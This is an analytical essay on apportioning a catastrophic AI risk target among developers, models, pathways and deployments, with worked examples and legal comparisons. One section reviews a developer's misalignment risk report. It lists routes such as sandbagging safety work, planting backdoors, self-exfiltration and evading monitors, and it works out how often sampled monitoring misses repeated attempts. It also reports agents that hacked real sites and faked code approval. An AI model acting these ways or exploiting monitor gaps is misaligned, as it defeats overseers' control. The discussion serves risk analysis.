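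The shares need not be equal, and regulators in other fields tolerate very different risks. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. British regulators treated an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office set the limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Differences in benefits or costs may explain some of that gap, but the regulators did not derive these limits by dividing a common target.

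Pathways can also overlap. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and attacks a power grid, the event fits under both loss of control and cyberattack. Counting it twice overstates the total and could force someone to cut the same risk twice. A regulator could avoid double counting by classifying each event by what started it, although investigators may not know that for months.

### From a share to a safeguard

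Once a pathway has a share, an analyst has to work out whether the risk fits inside it. Suppose a country allows AI to add 3 in 10,000 to the annual risk of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. While the result is small, the annual risk is roughly

G × A × p × h,

where G is the number of groups that want to carry out such an attack, A the attempts each makes in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds in releasing a working pathogen, and h the chance that a release kills a million people. The figures here are invented.

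| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, G | 50 | 80 |
| Attempts per group per year, A | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Chance of success, p | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a success kills a million people, h | 1% | 1% |
| Annual risk | 1 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 |

AI adds a risk of 5 in 10,000, which exceeds the permitted share of 3 in 10,000. An analyst who took the chances of success from a laboratory trial but assumed that attempts stayed at five a year would estimate the added risk at only 1.5 in 10,000, half the permitted share. The other 3.5 in 10,000 comes from extra attempts, because AI leads more groups to think an attack is worth trying.

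The chance of success also hides several steps. Koessler and colleagues mention five for a biological attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If each step had a 29% chance of success, an attacker would complete all five about 0.2% of the time. Raise each to 35% and the figure is about 0.5%. A model that helps by only six percentage points at each step therefore makes the whole attack two and a half times as likely to succeed. (Koessler and colleagues have another reason for separating the steps. If different assessors estimate each one, it is harder for a company to steer the total towards the answer it wants.)

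To get back within the share, the country has to cut the total by one-third, from 6 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. Because the factors multiply, a one-third cut in any one of them is enough. The chance of success might fall if developers made their models less helpful to attackers, or if companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their orders. Police could prevent four of the twelve attempts. Health agencies could stockpile vaccines and detect outbreaks sooner, which would lower the chance that a release kills a million people.

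Two measures that each remove 20% of the risk would leave 64% of it, or about 3.8 in 10,000, but only if they fail independently. A group skilled enough to get around a model's safeguards may also know how to get around DNA screening.

Vaccines also reduce the risk that existed without AI, so the result depends on which baseline is used. If they cut h by a third, the risk without AI falls to about 0.7 in 10,000 and the risk with AI falls to 4. AI then adds 3.3, which is still over the limit. If the baseline stays at its original value of 1, AI adds exactly 3 and passes. A regulator who wants outside defences to count in full should therefore keep the baseline fixed.

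The best reason to divide by pathway is that the calculation follows the way an attack would unfold. It therefore includes the contribution of a vaccine factory or a DNA supplier to reducing risk, which an account of models or developers would leave out. It also lets a government compare the cost of removing the same amount of risk in different places. If better screening is ten times cheaper than another month of safety work on a model for the same reduction, the government can start with screening.

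### Tying a test score to a limit

Developers need something they can check during training, well before anyone has counted terrorist groups. Campos and colleagues give an example of a suitable rule, which they label fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, its developer must maintain "cyber security level 3" to keep the annual risk of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (They actually write "economic damages below $500M", but presumably mean damage of at least that amount.)

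The security level comes from a five-level scale that the research organisation RAND devised for protecting model weights. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and rogue employees, but not the most capable states.

The rule connects a capability, a safeguard and a tolerated risk, and fixing any two determines the third. Suppose a model scores 60% and its security is weak. Thieves have a 15% chance of stealing it within a year, and a theft has a 6% chance of leading to an attack that causes at least $500 million in damage, so theft contributes 0.9% to the total risk. Customers who trick the model into ignoring its safeguards contribute another 0.5%. The total is 1.4%, which is over the limit. If level 3 security cuts the chance of theft to 5%, theft contributes 0.3% and the total falls to 0.8%.

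Suppose the next model scores 80% and is twice as useful to attackers. With the same security, the total is 1.6%. Even perfect security would leave 1% from customers, so the developer also has to control what customers can do. Campos and colleagues would track this with separate indicators, such as the number of interactions each month in which users bypass the safeguards. A single pair of numbers is therefore too simple for most pathways.

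The hardest part is justifying the 60%. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts make estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. The experts might be asked which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group became 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into an S&P 500 company. Results on tasks chosen this way would be more informative than an ordinary benchmark score. But they concede that linking tasks to risk is still difficult, and the survey would need repeating as defences changed.

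### Estimates from experts

Researchers have begun to estimate values for these models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the six-step methodology, builds nine models of different attacks. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts in a Delphi study, and language models simulating experts, estimate these factors from AI scores on Cybench and another benchmark. Repeated random draws from the range of estimates then produce a distribution for the total risk. In these models, AI increased all four factors to some degree, but the factor that helped attackers most differed between kinds of attack.

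For biology, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 experienced forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected AI to do this only after 2030, but one of OpenAI's models had already done it by the time the institute published the study in 2025. The median fell back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their proprietary models and governments made screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory.

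On those figures, AI adds 1.2 percentage points and the two safeguards remove 1.1 of them. That is encouraging, but the figures are judgements about events with almost no track record, and a median does not show how much the experts disagreed.

Disagreement grows quickly when analysts multiply uncertain numbers. Suppose each of the four factors in the pandemic example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all four errors pointed the same way, the result would be wrong by a factor of 81. If the errors were independent, a factor of nine would be more typical. With an error of that size, an estimate of 6 in 10,000 could mean a risk anywhere from about 0.7 to 54 in 10,000. That range is too wide to establish whether the risk is above 4 in 10,000, which is what the country needs to know.

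Averaging experts' answers wouldn't correct for a blind spot they all share. Finding the factor they disagree about most would be more useful. If they agree on the chance of success but not on the number of attackers, information from intelligence agencies could reduce the uncertainty more than another model evaluation would.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic has documented how its risks add up more fully than most developers have. Its misalignment analysis covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model that the company does not plan to release. The company tries to assess the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations in these models that remains after safeguards.

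*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the breakdown. With simpler symbols, it is

T = L + U + E.

T is the total. L is harm from natural misalignment through one of the eight listed pathways, U is harm from natural misalignment by any other route, and E is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI model deliberately engineered.

The eight pathways fall into pairs. A model could quietly hold back effort on safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or poisoning their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers and operate on its own, or keep running undetected inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

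Anthropic then splits L among three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, it multiplies the chance that it occurs by the expected harm if it does and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in particular circumstances.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
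|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

The probability of known misalignment is high because Anthropic has already observed it. The company considers the known examples far from catastrophic. Much of its case depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to evade oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is wrong, a lack of evidence for severe misalignment is much less reassuring.

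Part of the argument about safeguards is itself a chain. A misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do serious harm, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors activity, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then step in. This is sensible, but the second link depends heavily on where the attempts happen. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the monitor that reads both prompts and responses checks 25% of important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If a model makes ten independent attempts, the monitor has a 94% chance of sampling at least one at the higher rate. At the lower rate, even 100 attempts give only an 18% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 1,500 attempts.

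thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, is also sceptical that Anthropic would notice. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

### From "very low" to "low"

In its February report, Anthropic rated the equivalent risk, which it then called "sabotage", as very low. In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August, it had raised the rating to low.

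Anthropic raised the rating because the company had become less certain, not because the sum had come out higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". A Claude model that reviewed the section disclosed that senior people inside the company had argued for and against the higher rating.

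That caution seems right, also because the formula sums harms, and a sum of harms can't be smaller than its largest part. Anthropic rates engineered misalignment as "low", not "very low", so, as thezvi notes, the total would have to be at least "low" even if all eight listed pathways were negligible.

A regulator would have trouble doing much more with these ratings, because verbal ratings can't be added together. Suppose "low" covered any risk up to 1 in 10,000. The total for eight low pathways could then be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 in 10,000. A regulator can use the ratings to decide which arguments to examine, but not to work out how much of a risk target remains.

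The term for unlisted pathways, U, has the weakest support. Anthropic rates it as low because it considers its threat modelling sufficient. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds this unsatisfying, since it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of everything. A more specific objection, from thezvi's commentary, is that Anthropic designed its defences against the eight pathways it had already listed, so their success against those is poor evidence about a ninth that nobody was preparing for.

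The August report has no chapter or rating for offensive hacking, yet offensive hacking did more than anything else to change the misalignment rating. The UK's AI Security Institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with their normal safeguards removed and internet access switched on. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for it. Anthropic counted these events under misalignment, but the report would have had no entry for them if a criminal had used the same skills. If a regulator divided its target using the report's list of pathways, an unlisted pathway would receive no share.

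A listed pathway can also have a missing step. Anthropic runs filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters were off on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The fault also switched off the logs that would have recorded suspicious requests. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, and staff read the 62 flagged ones that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate testing. It found no clearly concerning misuse.

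Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report. It has since revised its rating for chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, and says that finding the gap makes it more likely that others exist. A regulator might have accepted the original rating for months. Anyone assigning a numerical share would be wise to leave some room for steps that nobody has thought of yet.

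### An outside check on one pathway

METR reviewed a different part of the February report, which argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR agreed with the rating but thought the report had not adequately supported it.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. A more basic problem was that the argument concentrated on full automation. AI could also be dangerous if it greatly sped up research before it could do all of it.

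METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report. It agreed mostly because of evidence that emerged after Anthropic published the rating, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a major field. A regulator that has to approve a pathway's risk in advance would not have this kind of later evidence.

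The August misalignment section received a narrower review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review for METR relatively lightweight because they relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers who work from a company's own document can spot a bad argument more easily than they can notice that a pathway has been left out.

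### A lead agency for each pathway

Even a perfect estimate would not settle who has to act on it. Suppose a terrorist plans an attack with Alder's model, solves laboratory problems with Birch's open-weight model, and buys DNA from a company that does not screen its orders. Alder, Birch, the DNA supplier, the police and the health service could each have reduced the risk, but as with the ransomware attacks on hospitals, none of them controls the whole pathway.

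Government agencies could be the duty holders. The health department could hold the share for biological attack, the cyber security agency the share for attacks on infrastructure, and an AI regulator the share for loss of control. Each would publish an estimate, decide which defences to pay for and explain itself to parliament if the risk exceeded its share. This arrangement suits the defences governments already run and the intelligence they already gather.

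The objection is that an agency may be accountable for a number it cannot control. For example, a 2013 US presidential directive assigned lead agencies to 16 kinds of critical infrastructure, and the Environmental Protection Agency became the lead for water. In 2023 it told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, and three states and two industry associations sued. A court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it within months. The agency remained the lead for water but had less power to protect water systems from hackers.

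Several agencies would also oversee the same AI model. The cyber security agency might want Alder to release a model excellent at finding software flaws, so that hospitals can fix theirs. The AI regulator might want to keep the same model private because it is hard to monitor. If each agency looks only at its own share, neither has to weigh the other's risk. Some office above them would have to settle the dispute, and it would need power over both Alder and the agencies.

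A lead agency still seems better than no duty holder, but only if it can order the most important safeguards itself. For biological attacks, that would mean giving the health department power over DNA suppliers and a formal say in what AI developers release.

### Market-share liability

Courts have faced a similar problem when many companies sold the same dangerous product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman who had developed a tumour sued the makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. She could not tell which company had made the pills her mother took, because some 200 companies had made the drug and decades had passed.

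The Supreme Court of California let her sue without identifying the maker. If she sued companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market, each would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills that harmed her. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly as much harm as its pills had caused. The court later made clear that no company had to cover another's part, so a victim who sued companies with 70% of the market could recover only 70% of the damages.

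Applied to AI, the rule would split a pathway's risk among the developers whose models could have contributed. It would also have the benefit of giving every developer a reason to keep good logs, which might prove that the attacker had not used its model. New York's highest court took an approach closer to the idea of a risk share in its 1989 DES ruling. It refused to let a company escape liability by proving that it had not made a particular victim's pills, because it wanted each company to pay for the risk it had imposed on the public as a whole.

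But one company's DES was as dangerous as another's, whereas AI models differ enormously in how dangerous they are. Suppose the models on the market add 4 in 10,000 to the risk of a biological attack. Alder has half the users and strong safeguards, and contributes 0.5 of that 4. Birch has 5% of the users and no safeguards, and contributes 3. Dividing by market share would charge Alder with 2 and Birch with 0.2. Alder would have to pay for risk that comes mostly from Birch, and Birch would have little reason to add safeguards. American courts have often refused to extend the DES rule to products such as asbestos because some versions were far more harmful than others.

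It is also unclear what the market would be. Birch may have no sales if it gives its weights away, and downloads do not show how many people use a model or what for. A regulator could weight each developer's share by how dangerous its model is, which would be much fairer. But it would then need an estimate of each model's risk, and with those estimates it could divide the risk directly, without market shares.

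## One target divided five ways: a worked example

An invented case with three developers shows how much the unit of account changes who has to cut risk. Each unit of risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe per year, and the arithmetic assumes that the risks add. The three developers together pose a risk of 80, and the target is 40, so they must cut a total of 40 however the regulator divides the target.

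### The three developers

Developer A has one powerful model. A's own staff use it for research, which creates a risk of 16 from loss of control, and A's one public service creates another 14 from misuse. Developer B made five smaller models from a single training run and sells each through a separate service. Developer C has published the weights of its only model. Three companies host copies, and an unknown number of people run private copies.

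| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Training compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Biological attack | 4 | 10 (2 per model) | 10 |
| Cyberattack | 10 | 20 (4 per model) | 10 |
| Loss of control | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total risk | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Risk by deployment | Internal use 16, public service 14 | Five services, 6 each | Three hosts, 5 each; private copies 5 |

Real risks would not simply add up, because attackers could combine A's model with one of B's. Banerjee and Raju face the same problem in their budget for a single AI system, and they require any risk beyond the sum of the parts to fit within the total budget. If such combinations added 4 here, the regulator would have only 36 left to divide.

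### The cuts

With equal shares, the regulator divides 40 by the number of entries. There are seven models, so each gets about 5.7. A's model has to come down from 30 to 5.7, while each of B's models has to come down only 0.3 from 6.

Division by pathway needs a second rule to split each pathway's cut among developers, because no developer accounts for all the risk in a pathway. Each of the three pathways gets 13.3, so cyberattack risk has to fall by 26.7. If developers cut in proportion to their contributions, B cuts 13.3 because it contributes half of the cyber risk, and the other two cut 6.7 each.

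The last two rows of the table use other rules of division. One gives each developer a share in proportion to its training compute, and the other halves every entry. (Because of rounding, some rows don't add up to exactly 40.)

| Division of the target | Entries | Share per entry | A cuts | B cuts | C's model cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By developer | 3 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| By training run | 3 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
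| By model | 7 | 5.7 | 24.3 | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| By pathway | 3 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
| By deployment | 11 | 3.6 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 4.1 from hosts, 1.4 from private copies |
| In proportion to FLOP | 3 | 20, 16.7 and 3.3 | 10 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Halving every entry | Any number | Half its present risk | 15 | 15 | 10 |

The choice matters most to B, which has to cut 1.4 if the regulator counts models and 17.8 if it counts pathways. A would prefer dividing by FLOP, which gives it half of the target for using half of the computing power. C would prefer dividing by deployment, because the hosts and the owners of private copies would then hold the shares.

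The choice of unit also affects which risks A has to reduce. If the regulator counts deployments, the risk from A's internal use has to fall from 16 to 3.6. If it counts pathways, the risk from loss of control has to fall only from 16 to 13.3, and most of A's cut comes from cyberattack. If it counts developers, A can choose which risks to cut. For example, it could stop using the model internally and reduce the risk from its public service by 0.7.

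Some of C's cuts are impossible. Nobody can recall the private copies, so any reduction has to come from the hosts, which account for 15. A cut of 14.3 would mean closing them almost completely. Division by FLOP would require a cut of 16.7, which C could not achieve even if every host shut down and none of their users switched to private copies. Under division by deployment, nobody can be told to make the cut of 1.4 assigned to private copies, so the total would end at 41.4 even if everyone else complied.

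Division by deployment also puts a burden on hosts, and experts might not support that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who assigned primary responsibility for most risks to AI developers and to governance bodies such as regulators, and comparatively little to infrastructure providers.

### Relabelling a model

Now suppose A changes only its paperwork. It registers its model as five models, each doing a fifth of the work and posing a risk of 6. The regulator then counts eleven models, and each gets 3.6 instead of 5.7.

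The risk to the public has not changed, but A's cut falls from 24.3 to 11.8 and B's rises from 1.4 to 11.8. C's rises from 14.3 to 16.4, which is more than C can achieve by closing every host.

Relabelling the model makes no difference if the regulator counts developers, runs or pathways, or divides by FLOP. It makes no difference to a count of deployments either, unless A can also pass off its public service as five services. In that case there are fifteen deployments, and A's cut falls from 22.7 to 14.

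Economists study the same arithmetic in bankruptcy, where creditors divide an estate that is too small to pay every claim in full. The target corresponds to the estate, and each source's present risk corresponds to a creditor's claim. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) describes three common rules. The first pays every creditor the same amount, up to the size of its claim. In this example, that gives equal shares, because every source's present risk exceeds an equal share of the target. The second makes every creditor lose the same amount, up to the size of its claim. The third pays creditors in proportion to their claims.

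Under equal losses, A would no longer gain by registering more models. If each of the seven original models had to cut 5.7, A would cut 5.7 in total, B 28.6 and C 5.7. Registering five models instead of one would raise A's cut to 18.2. But B would gain by presenting its five models as one. There would then be three models, each cutting 13.3, and B's total cut would fall from 28.6 to 13.3.

The proportional rule is the only one under which merging or splitting claims never changes the total award, given a few ordinary conditions such as treating equal claims equally. Zumer and colleagues cite a 1982 proof of this by O'Neill. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) finds the same within the family of rules it studies.

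### Why halving gives one answer

The reason is simple. Let T be the target and R the present total risk. If a developer's sources pose risks x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₖ, the proportional rule allows them

(T/R)x₁ + (T/R)x₂ + … + (T/R)xₖ = (T/R)(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ).

A developer's allowance depends only on its total, however that total is divided into sources. Here T/R is one-half. If the regulator counts A's model, it allows A half of 30, or 15. If it counts pathways, it allows A 2 for biological attack, 5 for cyberattack and 8 for loss of control, which also comes to 15.

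The choice of unit can therefore shift the burden between developers only when shares are not proportional to present risk. Even then it doesn't always do so, and here counting developers and counting runs give the same cuts because each developer has one run.

Division by pathway is proportional within each pathway, where cuts follow each developer's contribution, so A gains nothing by relabelling. The burden shifts because the three pathways get equal shares although their risks are 24, 40 and 16. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, analyse rules with this structure, which divide proportionally within each type of claim and then weight the types. They prove that, under a few mild conditions and with at least three claimants, only these rules stop a group from gaining by moving claims among its members.

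In their example of such a move, three creditors are owed 1, 3 and 3 and share an estate of 6. Equal awards give them 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor first transfers one unit of its claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone receives 2, so the first two get 4 between them instead of 3.5. A developer could similarly move a risky product to a partner that had more allowance than it needed.

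Reliability engineers, who divide a machine's permitted failure rate among its parts, use both kinds of rule. The Safety and Reliability Society's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* lists equal apportionment separately from a method named after the company ARINC. According to ReliaSoft's *ARINC Allocation Model*, the ARINC method sets new failure rates using weights based on the present ones. An engineer can correct an overly generous limit for a pump without worrying that the rule encouraged breakdowns, but AI developers might take more risk to get a larger allowance.

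### What proportional cuts reward

The proportional rule gives the largest allowances to the developers that were riskiest when the regulator measured them. Suppose B had spent heavily on safeguards the year before and halved its risk to 15. Total present risk would then be 65, and each developer could keep 40/65 of its own. B would have to cut again, to 9.2. Because of B's earlier cut, A could keep 18.5 instead of 15, and C could keep 12.3 instead of 10.

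Recalculating the shares each year would repeat the penalty. If the next target were 20 and everyone had halved their risk as required, B would get 7.5. If B had gone further and reached 10, it would get only 5.7.

In climate policy, grandfathering means giving polluters shares based on their past emissions. Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, looks for the best moral case for it. In the example, two equally well-off emitters produce 6 tonnes and 3 tonnes, and have to share 7. Once each has 3, one tonne remains. The low emitter can carry on as before and has little use for it, but without it the high emitter would have to halve its emissions, so the tonne should go to the high emitter.

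That gives a division of 4 and 3, whereas strict proportionality would give 4.7 and 2.3. Knight therefore defends only a moderate version, in which past emissions are one consideration among others. High emitters usually have more cheap cuts left to make, because low emitters have already made theirs.

The argument seems weaker still for AI. Emissions usually come with something people want, such as heat or transport, but some AI risk comes from missing safeguards that would have left users little worse off. The comparison with bankruptcy has a similar flaw, because no developer is entitled to endanger people the way a creditor is entitled to repayment.

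Proportional shares also give developers a reason to become riskier before the baseline is fixed. If A let its risk grow from 30 to 40, its allowance would rise from 15 to 17.8, and B's and C's allowances would fall. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The benefits of flipping environmental market rules* (2023) describes this kind of race among polluters before a permit market opens.

A might not even need to take the extra risk, since claiming to have taken it would have the same effect. Zumer and colleagues show that the proportional rule guarantees honest claims only if proving a true claim costs nothing and each dollar falsely claimed costs the claimant at least a dollar. Neither condition is likely to hold for AI risk, because good evidence is expensive and it is hard to prove that an estimate was dishonest.

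Grainger and Costello, who made the Wisconsin proposal, would reverse the rule by giving everyone the same number of permits and then taking some away for past emissions. The regulator could start each developer at 20 and deduct a quarter of its present risk. A and B would get 12.5 each and C would get 15, for a total of 40. The riskier developers would have the smaller allowances. But because every developer starts with the same amount, allowances would again depend on how many developers are counted, and A could gain by splitting into several companies.

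Another option is to tie allowances to output. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose this in *AI Cap-and-Trade* for the computing power that companies use to serve their users, aiming to save energy rather than prevent catastrophes. They reject equal allowances because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn many of them away. Instead, they would set each company's allowance by multiplying its output by an efficiency benchmark, with a possible adjustment for each company.

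Division by FLOP already works a little like this. It allows everyone a risk of 3.3 for each 10²⁶ FLOP of training, compared with present levels of 5 for A, 6 for B and 20 for C. C faces the largest cut because it has the most risk per FLOP. Training compute doesn't measure what the public gets from a model; if it did, this would be a good reason to cut C the most. Useful work done for customers might be a better measure of output, but nobody could count it for an open-weight model.

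Grandfathered shares could also expire. Resources for the Future's *The Ten-Year Rule* warns that permanent free allowances for the least efficient producers "may defy intuition about fairness and common sense". It proposes basing a new entrant's permits on forecast output for the first ten years, and after that on its actual output ten years earlier. A lag makes it less tempting to pollute to earn a larger allowance, because the reward comes so late. Ten years would be far too long for AI, because the shares would depend on models that nobody uses any more.

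### When one estimate is wrong by a factor of ten

All these ways of dividing the target depend on risk estimates that could be badly wrong. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people for the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. After learning that AI had not significantly helped novices in a laboratory trial, 65 of them answered again. Most kept or lowered their estimates, and the median fell to 0.2%.

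By that standard, a tenfold error is modest. Suppose A's risk from loss of control is really 1.6 or 160 instead of 16, and nothing else changes. The table gives the cuts for A, B and C in that order, assuming any unused allowance stays unused.

| Division of the target | If loss of control is 1.6 | If it is 160 |
|---|---|---|
| By developer or run | 2.3, 16.7, 6.7 | 160.7, 16.7, 6.7 |
| By model | 9.9, 1.4, 14.3 | 168.3, 1.4, 14.3 |
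| By pathway | 8.4, 17.8, 11.1 | 155.1, 17.8, 11.1 |
| By deployment | 10.4, 11.8, 5.5 | 166.7, 11.8, 5.5 |
| In proportion to FLOP | 0, 13.3, 16.7 | 154, 13.3, 16.7 |
| In proportion to present risk | 6.1, 11.7, 7.8 | 142.9, 24.6, 16.4 |

In every row but the last, the error affects only A. B and C have to make the same cuts as before because their shares don't depend on the estimate of A's risk. Under the proportional rule, the error affects everyone. At 160, B has to cut 24.6 instead of 15, although nothing about B has changed. A's allowance rises from 15 to 31, so discovering that A was far more dangerous than estimated would entitle it to about twice as much risk.

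The proportional rule therefore guards against relabelling, but an error about one model changes the shares of the others. Equal shares keep errors from spreading, but developers can gain by relabelling, at least when the unit is the model. Dividing by FLOP avoids both problems, but only because it doesn't take risk into account.

Equal shares do less to limit the effect of the error if the regulator reassigns unused allowances. If loss of control is estimated at 1.6, 11.7 of its 13.3 allowance goes unused. If the regulator shared that between the other two pathways, B's cut would fall from 17.8 to 12.4 and C's from 11.1 to 7.2. If the estimate later proved too low, the regulator would have to take those allowances back.

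Ordering everyone to halve their risk without stating the shares as numbers would be worse. If the true figure for loss of control were 160, present risk would be 224, and halving it would leave 112, nearly three times the target. The European Union made a related mistake with its first carbon caps. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *EU Emissions Trading System*, governments relied on estimates of companies' emissions instead of actual data and issued too many allowances. They could correct this once they had measured emissions, but a regulator of catastrophic AI risk may never have comparable measurements.

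Some errors would affect several developers at once. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) bases its model of AI-assisted cybercrime on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. All the paper's dollar results rise or fall with that estimate. For biological attack, the paper finds the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold.

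Their results measure damage rather than the chance of catastrophe, but a shared error of the same relative size would change the cuts required in the example. If every cyber risk were twice as high, A's total risk would be 40 and B's would be 50. If every cyber risk were a fifth as high, the totals would be 22 and 14. A regulator that divided the target by developer would require cuts of 26.7 from A and 36.7 from B in the first case, and 8.7 from A and 0.7 from B in the second. Counting models would make A cut more than B in both cases, but only because B has five entries on the list and A has one.

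## Giving different jobs to different units

The worked example used one unit at a time, but existing AI laws combine several. California, New York and the European Union each use computing power to determine which companies they cover, then hold those companies responsible and require them to assess their models. None assigns anyone a numerical share of a risk target.

### How current laws combine units

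California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and the final amendments to it in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect. In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they meet them. (The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. That is a separate category from general-purpose models.)

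| Job | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules cover | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk because training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Who answers | The developer | The provider |
| What companies assess | Each new or substantially modified model, and internal use | Each model, throughout its life |
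| What the limit applies to | No limit in law; developers set their own thresholds | Each model, under the provider's own criteria |

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations, so the law covers the developer before the model exists. The revenue test then decides which developers have the heavier duties. It counts the previous calendar year's revenue and includes affiliates, so if Alder moved its business into three subsidiaries with revenues of $200 million each, all three would still be "large".

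The revenue test doesn't cover a company that has raised $2 billion from investors and sold nothing. Such a company could train a model as capable as Alder's without having to publish a safety framework or report how it uses the model internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover it once it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. New York used to define large developers by compute, but it amended its law to use a revenue test like California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

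All these laws put the duties on a company, and New York goes furthest towards identifying that company. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a "person" to include joint ventures and groups acting in concert, which would help with a company like Cedar, the joint venture that Alder and Birch owned. Large developers have to register with a state office by 1 January, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is open. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the list won't cover models and agents, which Hadfield also wanted to register.

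In California and New York, a large developer summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk for each new model it releases. It also sends the state a summary of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. Illinois also requires an assessment of the company's own conduct. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it became the third state with such a law in July and the first to require an annual independent audit of developers' compliance.

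Under the European code, providers mainly assess models, but they use deployments as evidence. They have to consider the software around a model and the computing power available when people use it. They run lighter tests at trigger points during development, which they can define by training compute or by how many people have access. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached.

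### What the laws have instead of a risk share

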